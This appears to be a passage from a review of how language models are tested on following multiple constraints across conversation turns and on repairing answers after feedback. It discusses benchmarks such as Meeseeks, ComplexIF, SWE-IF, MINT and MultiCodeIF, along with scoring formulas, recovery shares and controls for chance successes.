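The paper's error analysis covers cases where one of ten models solved the original task but failed once the user had discussed a change. Where the change was rejected, the rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 wrong answers. Where a requirement was replaced, the old requirement appeared in 201 of 649. The check covered explanations and code comments as well as the solution itself, so the presence of old content in an answer doesn't prove that the content caused the error. Still, a model that keeps following a cancelled rule needs a different remedy from one that stops following a current rule.

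### Finding the mistake after a rejection

Even when the user objects, it may be hard to tell which earlier turn caused the problem. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records this as a flight before 6 p.m., so every flight it then suggests is wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant learns that something is wrong, but not whether it misunderstood the time, the price or the destination.

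The Loci method treats each interpretation as a rule that excludes some flights. After a rejection, it estimates the probability that each remaining flight is the one the user wants, including flights the assistant had excluded. An interpretation's score is the total probability of the flights it excludes. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that only the time rule excludes the right flight, a 30% chance that only the price rule does, and a 10% chance that both do. The time rule then scores 70% and the price rule 40%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because both rules may be wrong.

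Loci drops an interpretation with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise carries on. Morosini and colleagues tested it on guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions to identify what a simulated user had in mind. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed 8.1 further interactions on average, compared with 41.8 for starting over. In each of the four subject areas, it needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative.

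They also had Llama itself pick the interpretations most likely to be wrong. With the same repair procedure, Loci's choices led to 41.1% fewer interactions on average than Llama's. So a model that misread a conversation may be bad at finding its own misreading, though the experiments used small models and a user with a fixed goal from a known list.

Loci starts only after a rejection, and a test that allows one attempt per turn includes no rejections. A misreading at turn 2 can therefore lower the score at every later turn, even if the model could have recovered quickly after being told "no".

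### More constraints or a longer conversation

ComplexIF uses fixed earlier replies and scores only the final answer, so the model's own early mistakes don't affect the score. Xu and colleagues also varied the number of constraints separately from the number of user messages, which makes it easier to tell the two effects apart.

The constraints in the 1,245 program-checked tasks come from IFBench, a harder benchmark in the style of IFEval. The first constraint is always in the opening message, and any others come later. In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with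 "Sea-light".

To make sure every task was possible, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 write up to eight final answers, and kept the task only if at least one answer met every constraint. Human performance is another check. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of conversations about images with instructions spread over several turns, human raters followed an average of 94% of the instructions at each turn.

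Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, at 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The table shows how the results changed with the number of constraints.

| Percentage | One constraint | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-pass rate, average | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Individual constraints met, average | 33.4 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| Full-pass rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
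| Full-pass rate, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 |

The full-pass rate drops sharply while the share of individual constraints met does not, as expected from the arithmetic. The models' full-pass rate was higher than it would have been if failures were independent, by 3 points for two constraints and 6 for three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to failures clustering in the hardest tasks.

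The same pattern appears in another 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone or audience, most of which a model has to judge. The average full-pass rate was 75.7% on tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20, though models met 84% to 93% of individual requirements regardless of how many a task had.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Harada and colleagues that some constraints get much harder when combined with others. The filter may explain part of the difference. One very hard constraint is enough to make all eight answers fail, and a task with three constraints is more likely to contain one. The three-constraint tasks left after filtering may therefore have easier constraints, which would hide some of the added difficulty.

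Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten user messages. The estimated gain was 0.53 points per message (standard error 0.46), and a loss of more than about 2 points between four and ten messages falls outside the 95% range. Models also met constraints from the opening message about as often as they met more recent constraints. Xu and colleagues note that they can't fully separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the first constraint's age, since that constraint always comes in the first message.

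This is good evidence against rapid forgetting in short conversations, but it doesn't rule out forgetting in longer ones. In SEQUOR, accuracy fell over 50 turns even when the user set only one constraint, so an accumulation of constraints can't explain that drop. ComplexIF's fixed replies may also help the tested model, because strong models wrote them and some of the replies show how to follow the rules.

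Kwan and colleagues separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of distance between a document and the questions about it by adding unrelated turns either before the document or between the document and the questions. Both versions were equally long, but only the second increased the distance. With six extra turns, Qwen-chat-14B's rating fell from 6.30 to 6.18 when the turns came before the document and to 5.17 when they came after it. GPT-4's rating hardly changed in either case.

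### The same constraints in one message

The most direct way to test whether the conversation itself lowers the score is to give the model all the same rules at once. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-IF* with 31 models and two sets of programming problems. Each problem had five style rules, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. In one setup, the model received the problem and all the rules in a single message. In the other, it wrote the code first, then revised it after each message, which added one rule. They checked only the last version of the code, against all the rules given so far.

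GPT-5's full-pass rates on the rules for the first set of problems, which cover practical programming tasks, were:

| Number of rules | All in one message | One rule per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 48.5% |

GPT-5 did even worse when it received all the rules together (middle column), so its fall from 84.9% to 48.5% isn't evidence that it struggles with long conversations. Averaged over all the models, spreading the rules over several messages raised the full-pass rate by 3 to 4.5 points on the practical tasks and by about 8 points on the second set, the programming contest problems. There were exceptions, such as Claude 4 Opus, which fully passed 46.8% of the practical tasks with five rules in one message and 42.1% with one rule per message.

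The gain came at a cost, because the revisions broke more working code. Zhong and colleagues measured this as the relative fall in the share of problems whose code passed its functional tests:

regression = (share passing without added rules − share passing with them) ÷ share passing without added rules

On the practical tasks with five rules, regression averaged 5.76% with a single message and 9.31% with several. A test of the style rules alone would not have shown this.

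When the rules came one at a time, the models also followed the most recent rule best, so they may still have been losing some of the older ones. They may have done better overall because they could concentrate on one change at a time, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, or because they had more chances to rewrite the code. To separate these explanations, a test could give the model all five rules at once and then let it revise its code as many times as in the other version, without adding rules or reporting faults.

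## Building a test with feedback and retries

The designer of a retry test has to build a loop with these steps:

1. Give the model a task with several constraints.
2. Collect its answer.
3. Extract the parts of the answer that the checker needs.
4. Check every constraint.
5. Stop if the answer meets them all or the model has used up its rounds.
6. Otherwise, turn the failures into a message, send it to the model and go back to step 2.

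Meeseeks is a good example to follow through the loop, because the guide to its public code, Meituan LongCat's *Meeseeks Benchmark*, shows a task, its checks and the message that follows a failure. (LongCat is the AI team of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.)

### Writing the task

The task asks for comments on short videos, written from a consumer's point of view. The model has to produce 32 informal comments and 40 formal ones. Each must be exactly seven characters long, and none may contain "this", "good" or "that". Meeseeks makes five checks:

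- Are there 32 informal comments?
- Are there 40 formal comments?
- Is every comment exactly seven characters long?
- Are all the comments different?
- Do all the comments avoid the forbidden words?

The third check is harder than it looks because it covers all 72 comments at once. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each comment's length right, it would get all 72 right a little under half the time. This suits a retry test well, because many first attempts will fail over a small fault that a message can identify.

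The fourth check is a problem because the request never says that the comments must differ. Most people would assume so, but if a model repeats a comment, the feedback is the first place the rule is stated. Some of the model's improvement in the next round would then come from being given a new requirement, as happened with RefineBench's hidden checklists. The designer can avoid this by stating every constraint in the request.

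Another gap is that the first two checks are labeled for counting but none is labeled for tone, so 72 equally stiff comments might pass. Objective constraints make feedback more reliable, but a model can satisfy all of them and still write something nobody would want to use.

A designer also has to make sure that each task is possible. An impossible task does more harm in a test with retries, because the model fails every round instead of once and looks unable to repair its mistakes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form that accompanies their conference paper, that human annotators checked the Meeseeks data for logical errors and inconsistencies about time. The annotators had no written instructions because the researchers considered the work simple enough to do without them.

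ComplexIF's filter, which kept only tasks that a strong model had solved, would be a useful second check, though it also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for today's models.

### Extracting the part that counts

Models rarely return only the 72 comments. A typical answer might open with "Sure, here are your comments", put a heading above each group, number the lines and end with an offer to write more. The checker must first extract the comments and identify which group each one is in. A program that counts the characters in "1. love it" gets ten, but the comment has only seven, including the space. IFEval's loose score wouldn't help, because it leaves the numbering in place.

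A second model could copy out the comments, but it would have to reproduce all 72 exactly, and models sometimes skip an item or tidy up the language. If the second model copies "mom prouds of you" as "mom is proud of you", the checker will measure a comment that the tested model never wrote.

In *Ask, Fail, Repeat*, Wang and colleagues had a model write extraction code instead. For the comments, the code might find the two headings, take the lines below each one and strip the numbers. The model still has to identify how the answer is laid out, but the code copies the text without changing it.

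This raised the combined accuracy of extraction and checking from 78.7% to 98.4% on the benchmark's own data. The difference matters more when a task has several constraints. If those rates applied independently to each of the five checks, the chance of getting all five verdicts right would rise from 30% to 92%. Accuracy could be lower on new tasks, because models may format their answers in ways that the extraction model handles less well.

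*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2026) extracts text differently. It tests models on programming projects, where an answer may be much longer than a list of comments. The software cuts the answer into chunks and uses a language model's numerical representations of the chunks and requirements to find the chunk most similar to each requirement. A judging model then receives only that chunk and checks whether it meets the requirement.

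This keeps the judge's input short, but it works badly for requirements that depend on several parts of the answer. One chunk might load a dataset correctly while another replaces it with dummy data. It also wouldn't work for the video comments, since a judge that sees one chunk at a time can't check whether two comments in different chunks are the same.

Running Meeseeks requires three models: the one being tested, one for extraction and one for scoring. Meituan LongCat recommends Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for extraction and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B for scoring. However, the entries in the settings file that begin with "QWEN_CODER" are for the scoring model, so someone who fills them in by name will swap the two.

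According to the guide, one model can also fill all three roles. This is convenient for trying out the code but a bad idea for comparing models, because each would have a different checker. A model that misreads a constraint might misread it the same way when scoring its own answer.

### Checking every constraint and computing the score

The checker has to test every constraint in every round, including those the previous answer met. Otherwise a model could introduce a forbidden word while shortening a comment and still receive a full pass.

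Meeseeks reports two scores. One is the utility rate, or full-pass rate. If the loop stops as soon as an answer passes, this rate after round r is:

utility rate = tasks with a full pass in any round up to r ÷ all tasks

This number can't fall from one round to the next, because a task that has passed never goes back to the model. Scores do fall on tests that add constraints at every turn.

The Meeseeks score gives partial credit. If every check has equal weight, the score for one answer with k checks is:

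s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) ÷ k

Each v is 1 or 0, as in the formula for a full pass. The score for N tasks is then the average:

Meeseeks score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

Suppose one of the 72 comments is too long, but the answer passes the other four checks. The answer contributes nothing to the utility rate but gets 4 ÷ 5 = 80% in partial credit. If the model shortens the comment in the second round without breaking anything else, both figures rise to 100%.

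Partial credit depends heavily on the weights. Meeseeks labels each check with capability tags for the skills it tests, so that users can compare models skill by skill. In the example, the two checks on the number of comments share one tag, while the length check has two, one for writing texts of up to ten words and one for hitting an exact length. The five checks have five different tags in total, and the answer with one long comment fails two of them. Weighted by tag, it would get 60% instead of 80%.

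Neither weighting is obviously right. Weighting checks equally gives more influence to skills that the task tests repeatedly, while weighting tags equally can count a single fault twice. Partial-credit scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even if both are described as the share of requirements met. The utility rate doesn't have this problem, because the weights don't affect whether an answer passed every check.

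### Writing the message

When a comment has the wrong length, Meeseeks sends a message with four parts: a statement that the response has issues, the name of the failed check, the evidence, and an instruction to output only a corrected response. For the comment "mom prouds of you", the evidence is "Content character count does not match range[7, 7]", followed by the comment and a count of 4.

A program can build this message from a template. "Range[7, 7]" looks like the output of a general function for length limits, with seven as both the minimum and the maximum. The same function could report that a 410-word story falls outside a range of 0 to 400. A template makes feedback easy to produce and keeps its wording the same for every model, but the message reads more like an error log than a user's complaint.

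The closing instruction makes the next answer easier to extract, because the answer should come without an apology or an explanation of the changes. But a model that normally works through corrections in its visible answer can't do so without breaking the instruction. Models with a separate reasoning stage can work through corrections there, so the instruction may favour them slightly.

The message in the example mistakenly reports a word count as a character count. "Mom prouds of you" has four words, but 17 characters with spaces and 14 without. The mistake probably arose because the task was originally in Chinese, where people usually measure text length in characters. If a model took the original request literally and wrote "love it", which has seven characters, the checker would report a count of 2. To pass, the model would have to work out from the feedback that "characters" means "words".

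Before running any models, a designer can catch errors like this by writing one answer that should pass and several that should each fail one check. If "love it" fails, either the request or the checker needs to change. Reading the resulting messages in the form a model receives them also helps, since a message can be confusing even if the verdict is right.

After sending the message, the test collects a complete new answer. A model might instead return only the corrected comment, which would be reasonable in a real conversation but would fail the checks for 32 and 40 comments. "Your corrected response" is somewhat ambiguous, so if the test needs the full list again, the message should include a request for it.

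### Three versions of Meeseeks

"The Meeseeks result" can refer to quite different tests, because the benchmark has changed a lot since 2025.

| Version | Languages | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask, Fail, Repeat*, 2025 | Chinese | Three rounds, 38 capability tags |
| *Meeseeks*, July 2026 | Chinese and English | 20 rounds, 32 capability tags, over 700 tasks |
| *Meeseeks-Multilingual*, 2026 | Adds further languages | Separate scores for general and regional constraints |

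The final utility rate is measured after three rounds in the 2025 paper and after 20 in the July 2026 paper. Models get 17 more chances in the later test, which also uses a different set of tasks, so a higher rate wouldn't show that models had improved. Wang and colleagues published the 20-round version in the Findings of ACL, a major conference on language processing. The latest preprint still contains the 2025 text, which describes the three-round test.

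Reproducing old results may also be difficult. Meituan LongCat removed the earlier versions from its guide while a paper was under review, and the July paper and the multilingual paper point to different code repositories. A report of Meeseeks scores should therefore give the version, language and round, and the models used for extraction and scoring.

*Meeseeks-Multilingual* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark beyond Chinese and English. The public code has options for eleven languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. Trained annotators produced all the data without a language model. This is slower than generating tasks automatically, but it avoids tasks that read like translations or reflect a particular model's habits.

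Meeseeks-Multilingual's main design change is to separate general constraints from regional ones. General constraints, such as word counts and keyword rules, make sense in any language. Regional constraints depend on the language, such as rules about kana, the two Japanese scripts in which each character stands for a sound. Suppose a model has to write a Japanese slogan of exactly ten characters using only kana. If it writes ten characters but one is Chinese-derived, it has followed the general constraint and broken the regional one. A combined score wouldn't show which kind of constraint the model broke, so a low score in Japanese might look like a general weakness at following instructions.

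Even the general constraints need different programs in different languages. Counting words is fairly easy in English, which puts spaces between them, but in Chinese and Japanese a program has to decide where each word ends. Meeseeks's installation script adds separate language-processing libraries for several languages, including these two. Two such libraries can divide the same sentence differently, so an answer could pass with one and fail with the other. Where possible, it's safer to set limits for Chinese and Japanese tasks in characters.

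Separate scores would also have helped explain o1-preview's steep fall in Russian on Multi-IF, because they would at least have shown whether the model had trouble with rules that apply in every language.

### Loops that run code or give hints

Meeseeks returns only a list of faults. Other retry tests let the model collect information between attempts or give it instructions from a second model.

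A different group, led by Xingyao Wang, introduced an early example, MINT, in 2023. It covers reasoning, programming and decision-making tasks. The model has up to five turns, and in each it can either run Python code and see the result or propose a solution. It can propose at most two solutions. In some runs, GPT-4 plays a user who comments on the model's latest step.

Five turns in MINT therefore include at most two attempts at the task. A model might use three turns to explore the problem, then propose a wrong solution and then a better one. Its final score depends on both how well it uses the code tool and how well it responds to feedback. MINT runs the models with and without GPT-4's comments, which shows how much the comments add. Tools can complicate a test of instruction following in the same way, because a model that can run a word counter may never need feedback that its story is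 too long.

MultiCodeIF, from 2025, is closer to Meeseeks. It has 2,021 automatically generated programming tasks in 14 languages, with 27 types of constraint on what the code does and how it is written. Some tasks add constraints level by level. In others, the model gets structured feedback on the constraints it broke and has to revise its work, over four rounds. A designer can therefore use one benchmark, with the same kinds of constraint, to test whether a model struggles with added requirements or with repairing its work.

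Programming tasks raise a difficulty that the video comments don't. Some requirements make sense only after others have succeeded. A program that can't load its data can't train a model on them either, so a single early fault may make everything after it fail. Rontogiannis and colleagues deal with this by drawing up a graph of requirements for each task, with arrows from each requirement to those that depend on it. A requirement earns credit only if the requirements it depends on have also passed:

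score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of requirements. Each c is 1 if the answer meets the corresponding requirement and all its prerequisites, and 0 otherwise. Rontogiannis and colleagues calculate this score for the first answer and again at the end of the loop.

Between answers, their software runs the submitted code in an isolated environment and passes the output and any errors to another language model, the "interviewer". The interviewer also receives the requirement graph and a correct reference solution. It writes a few hints about the failed requirements, and the tested model revises its code. The loop ends when the interviewer marks every requirement as met or the tested model reaches a fixed limit.

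Feedback and a retry let the model get past an early mistake, so the test can also measure its work on the later steps. But the rise in score can overstate how much the model corrected. Suppose a task has five requirements: loading a dataset, three steps that each depend on the dataset, and writing a short user guide. The model gets everything right except the loading step, so the three dependent steps fail too and it scores 20% for the guide alone. One hint about loading then raises the score to 100%, an 80-point gain from a single repair. To measure self-correction, a designer would also need to count the requirements that failed because of their own errors and how many of those the model fixed.

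At least one of the hints leaves the model little to work out, although Rontogiannis and colleagues describe them as minimal and asked experts to rate how relevant and useful they were. This hint, for OpenAI's o3-mini, says that the code doesn't load a set of Amazon reviews properly, then gives the file to edit, the function to call, and the exact names of the dataset and its configuration. It also asks for comments in the code that refer to the requirement. These wouldn't change what the program does, but they could help the judge find the relevant code, so part of a later gain might come from presenting the code in a way that suits the judge.

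Access to the reference solution makes such detailed hints possible, so the solution has to be right. The tasks come from DevAI, a set of 55 programming projects that came without reference solutions, so the researchers made their own. The judge ruled that most of these met every requirement, but in computer vision only 9 of 14 did. Some tasks relied on datasets that were no longer available online, and in other cases the judge rejected correct work. If the reference can't pass, a tested model may keep revising good code until it runs out of rounds.

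Finally, the interviewer ends the loop, but a separate judge produces the score. If the interviewer is more lenient than the judge, it may end the loop before the model reaches a full pass, leaving rounds unused. If it is stricter, the model has to keep changing code that the judge would accept. Meeseeks-style tests can avoid this by using the same verdicts for the feedback, the stopping rule and the score. The interviewer's hints are still useful when a list of faults wouldn't be enough to help a model make progress, as with a long program that crashes on its first line.

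### How many rounds to allow

The cost of a retry test depends mostly on the tasks that models fail repeatedly. If fᵣ is the share of tasks that still haven't passed after round r, a test with N tasks and a limit of R rounds needs this many attempts:

attempts = N × (1 + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_{R−1})

If a benchmark has 700 tasks and a model passes 70% of them on the first attempt and never passes the rest, a limit of three rounds leads to 1,120 attempts, five rounds to 1,540 and 20 rounds to 4,690. The last 15 rounds triple the number of attempts without changing the utility rate. Each attempt also needs extraction and checking, so the number of model calls is even higher.

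The conversations get longer too. If the model receives its whole history each time, the second round includes one earlier answer, the third includes two, and so on. A task that never passes therefore resends a total of three old answers over three rounds, or 190 over 20 rounds. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the bill, but the model still has to find the latest feedback among up to 19 faulty answers.

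A designer can shorten the history by sending just the original request, the latest answer and the latest feedback. This uses fewer tokens and removes the old mistakes, but it removes the record of what the model has tried. Tests with full and shortened histories measure somewhat different abilities, so the designer should report which one the benchmark uses.

A few rounds may be enough to compare models. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the overall ranking of models in Meeseeks-Multilingual settled by the fifth round. This implies that some models changed places before then, so a single attempt wouldn't have given the same order. The rankings for regional constraints took longer to settle, possibly because each is based on fewer tasks, so a couple of late passes can change the order.

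Scores can keep rising after the ranking has stabilized if all the models improve at about the same pace. Someone who wants to know how many tasks a model can eventually complete needs a higher limit, and the 20 rounds of the July 2026 version serve that purpose better. Wang and colleagues report that nearly all models still fell short after the 20th round.

A high limit also makes it easier to pass by luck. A model that ignores the feedback and writes a new answer each round, with an independent 10% chance of passing, would pass 27% of tasks within three rounds, 41% within five and 88% within 20. The final figure would look like excellent self-correction, though the model had corrected nothing. With the 72 comments, a model that edits only the faulty ones leaves the rest unchanged, while one that starts again risks new errors in all of them. Both might eventually pass, differing mainly in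 how many rounds they take.

The limit should also depend on the intended use. A person who asks for video comments will probably not explain the same mistake 19 times, so two or three rounds would be more realistic. A company that checks each answer with software could allow more, as long as an extra attempt costs less than having an employee fix the answer.

Designers don't have to choose a limit on rounds before they run the test. The Meeseeks code saves detailed results and summary statistics for each round, so a single long run also provides the scores for every shorter limit. This works only if the model doesn't know how many rounds it has. MINT tells the model how many turns and proposals remain, and a model that expects five turns may spend the first three exploring. Its score after the third turn may then be lower than if it had known it had only three.

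## Scoring later attempts

A retry test produces a full-pass rate for every round, and people usually quote the last one. That rate combines tasks the model got right unaided with tasks it got right later, and simple arithmetic can separate the two groups. Some of the later successes may be luck, and measuring how many requires an extra experiment.

### Three rounds of Meeseeks

In the 2025 version of Meeseeks, Wang and colleagues gave 11 models up to three attempts at each task. The table shows full-pass rates for seven of them. These models are all old now, so the scores are useful mainly as examples of how results can change between rounds.

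| Model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Gain in points | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 58.3% | 78.1% | 19.8 | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2% | 69.7% | 21.5 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 66.1% | 30.2 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6% | 54.7% | 22.1 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 31.5% | 55.8% | 24.3 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.8% | 47.1% | 19.3 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.8% | 42.8% | 15.0 | 21% |

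Wang and colleagues mention a gain of over 50 percentage points, but the largest gain in their table is 30 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They must mean a relative gain, since that model's rate was 84% higher in round 3 than in round 1.

The two Qwen models started level, and the smaller one finished 4.3 points ahead. Other gaps narrowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, led the ordinary version by 12.3 points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 3.6 in the third. After receiving feedback once, the ordinary version had passed 57.3% of the tasks, more than the thinking version passed on its first attempt. The gap may have narrowed because the thinking version had already caught many of the mistakes that feedback would have pointed out.

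In the one reversal, DeepSeek-R1 began 1.1 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and ended 1.1 points behind, which is probably too small a change to mean anything. Even with 700 tasks, roughly the size of the later version of Meeseeks, the gap between two models that each pass about half has a standard error of up to 2.7 points if their results are independent. The real error is likely somewhat smaller because both models attempt the same tasks. By the same estimate, the split between the Qwen models could also be chance, but the narrowing between the two Claude versions is harder to attribute to chance.

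### The recovery share

A late full-pass rate rewards a good start. The recovery share, in the table's last column, adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the share of tasks that the model failed at first:

recovery share = (rate by round r − rate in round 1) ÷ (1 − rate in round 1)

For the first and third models in the table, this gives:

o3-mini (high): (0.781 − 0.583) ÷ (1 − 0.583) = 0.198 ÷ 0.417 ≈ 47%
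Claude 3.7 Sonnet: (0.661 − 0.359) ÷ (1 − 0.359) = 0.302 ÷ 0.641 ≈ 47%

Claude started 22 points behind o3-mini, but both models recovered the same share of their failures. These shares aren't directly comparable, because each model was retrying its own failures and o3-mini had presumably passed many of the easier tasks that Claude failed. If so, o3-mini's remaining tasks were harder, and the equal share suggests that it was better at repairing answers.

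A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models failed on the first attempt. Even then, one model's answer might be a word too long while the other's breaks every constraint. Giving both models the same faulty answer would remove that difference, but at least one of them would then be correcting a mistake it didn't make.

The recovery share gets less reliable as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that fails 64% of tasks at first can still recover up to 92% of its failures, but one that fails only 10% can recover at most half. The impossible tasks make the second model look bad at repair. It also has few failures to measure. With 700 tasks, it would retry just 70, and a recovery share of 50% would have a standard error of 6 points.

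The share also varies from one benchmark to another, as results from the programming benchmark MultiCodeIF illustrate. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), the researchers gave two models up to four chances to repair each failed answer. The full-pass rates were:

| Model | First answer | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
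| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Claude's lead grows from 0.9 points to 4.8 in the paper's figures, although according to its text the gap between the models narrows by the end.

Two repairs make three attempts, the same number as in Meeseeks. By that point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had recovered 36% of its failures, compared with 47% in Meeseeks. Because the same model's recovery share can differ between benchmarks, comparing models only makes sense within one benchmark.

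The first-answer scores exactly match the two models' averages on MultiCodeIF's 1,526 single-constraint tasks, so the repair experiment almost certainly used those. With only one constraint, a model can't break another while fixing the first. The feedback repeats the request, returns the faulty code and names any failed constraints, so on these tasks the only new information is that the code failed.

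Tasks with several constraints would be a harder test of repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully passed 50.3% of data-structure tasks with one constraint but only 20.6% of those with four. The repair results don't show how much feedback would raise the 20.6% pass rate.

### Correction or just another draw

Some answers would pass on a second attempt even if the model had learned nothing from the first. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A retry test counts these chance successes as recoveries, along with the successes that come from learning from the first attempt.

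Wang and colleagues don't test for this, but their published rates are enough to calculate how much luck could explain. The calculation here is an addition to their results. Suppose that a model ignores the feedback and writes a fresh answer each time, and that p is its average chance of passing. If every task is equally difficult, it will pass this share of tasks within three attempts:

1 − (1 − p)³

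Applying a model's average pass rate to every task gives an upper limit on the share it will pass within three attempts. If some tasks are harder than others, it will pass fewer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance per attempt on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, which averages 50%. The formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.5)³, or 87.5%. But the model will pass 99.9% of the easy tasks and 27.1% of the hard ones within three attempts, or 63.5% overall. Extra attempts add little on the easy tasks, which the model usually passes the first time, and it still fails most of the hard ones.

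With each model's rate in round 1 as p, the limits are:

| Model | Actual rate by round 3 | Most that three fresh draws could give |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 78.1% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.7% | 86.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.8% | 62.4% |

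Every model is below its limit, including the other four that Wang and colleagues tested, so their table alone can't show that feedback helped. It doesn't show that feedback was useless either. With three independent attempts and no feedback, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored between 35.9%, if its chance of success on every task was either 0% or 100%, and 73.7%, if all the tasks were equally hard. Its actual score was 66.1%, so feedback could have raised it by as much as 30 points or lowered it by almost 8.

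Luck alone can come close to reproducing a model's scores in every round. Suppose o3-mini had a 74% chance of passing each of 79% of the tasks on every attempt, and no chance of passing the rest. Without any correction, its full-pass rates would be 58.5%, 73.7% and 77.6% after one, two and three attempts. Its actual rates were 58.3%, 73.4% and 78.1%.

We can't tell from these three numbers whether o3-mini used its feedback, because a model that repairs its mistakes can produce the same numbers as one that just tries again without using the feedback. Telling a model that a comment has four characters instead of seven probably does help it fix the comment.

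The limit also becomes less useful with more attempts and stronger models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five attempts in MultiCodeIF, it is 99.3%, which almost no result could exceed. The limit is more useful when a model's score starts low and finishes high. A model that passes 30% of tasks at first can't expect to pass more than 83% in five fresh draws. Lee and colleagues found that most large models passed 90% by the fifth turn of RefineBench when they received feedback. If those models started near Gemini 2.5 Pro's unaided score of about 30%, luck can't explain the improvement, though learning the hidden checklist items might.

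There is a second check for anyone who has results from every round. If a model makes only fresh draws, it tends to pass the easier tasks first, so its chance of passing the tasks that remain should never rise from one round to the next. To estimate that chance, divide the gain in each round by the share of tasks still unpassed before it:

| Model and test | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
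|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high), Meeseeks | 58% | 36% | 18% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, Meeseeks | 48% | 25% | 22% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meeseeks | 36% | 33% | 21% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MultiCodeIF | 63% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, MultiCodeIF | 62% | 22% | 12% | 13% | 4% |

The Meeseeks figures fall with each attempt, as expected if each attempt is a fresh draw. In MultiCodeIF, Claude's chance of success rises from 18% to 25% on the fourth attempt, which fresh draws don't explain. If the experiment used all 1,526 single-constraint tasks, the rise is about twice its standard error, so it is only weak evidence that something else was happening.

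### A control for luck

To find out how much the feedback contributes, a designer can collect one first answer per task, set aside the tasks that failed and retry them in three ways:

1. Fresh draws: the model gets the original request in a new conversation, with no sign of the earlier answer.
2. Retries without information: the faulty answer stays in the conversation, and the user writes only "That answer doesn't meet the request. Please try again."
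3. Retries with feedback: the faulty answer stays in the conversation, and the user lists the faults.

Each version should allow the same number of attempts, use the same checker and stop when an answer passes. Suppose the recovery shares are 30% with fresh draws, 25% with uninformative retries and 47% with feedback. Listing the faults then raises recovery by 22 points over a bare complaint. The drop from 30% to 25% would suggest that seeing the faulty answer makes recovery less likely, for instance because the model copies parts of it.

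Without the fresh draws, the designer would miss that drop and might overestimate how much feedback helps. In this example, someone who wants as many correct answers as possible gains 17 points, not 22, by sending feedback instead of starting again.

All three versions should start from the same first answers. Otherwise, one might do better because it started with easier failures. The differences also need to be large enough to measure. If 420 of 700 tasks fail at first and two versions each recover about half of them, the difference between their recovery rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points before accounting for the shared tasks, so a gap of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence that one version is better.

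Designers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero to make results easier to reproduce. At that setting, a fresh draw usually repeats the same faulty answer, so the first control would fail for a trivial reason. A retry might produce a different answer just because it changes the text the model receives. The designer should therefore run all three versions at the temperature people will use, or a higher one.

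Lee and colleagues' RefineBench comes close to part of this design, because it compares retries with and without feedback. But the models that got no feedback weren't told whether their answers had failed, so the difference between the two conditions includes the benefit of knowing that. A stricter control would send messages that look like feedback but don't help, such as the shuffled error messages in one theorem-proving experiment.

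MultiCodeIF's repair experiment, which uses single-constraint tasks, resembles the second version more than the third. The models fixed 22% of their failures after one such message, but the experiment had no comparison with fresh attempts made without the message, so it's unclear how much the message helped.

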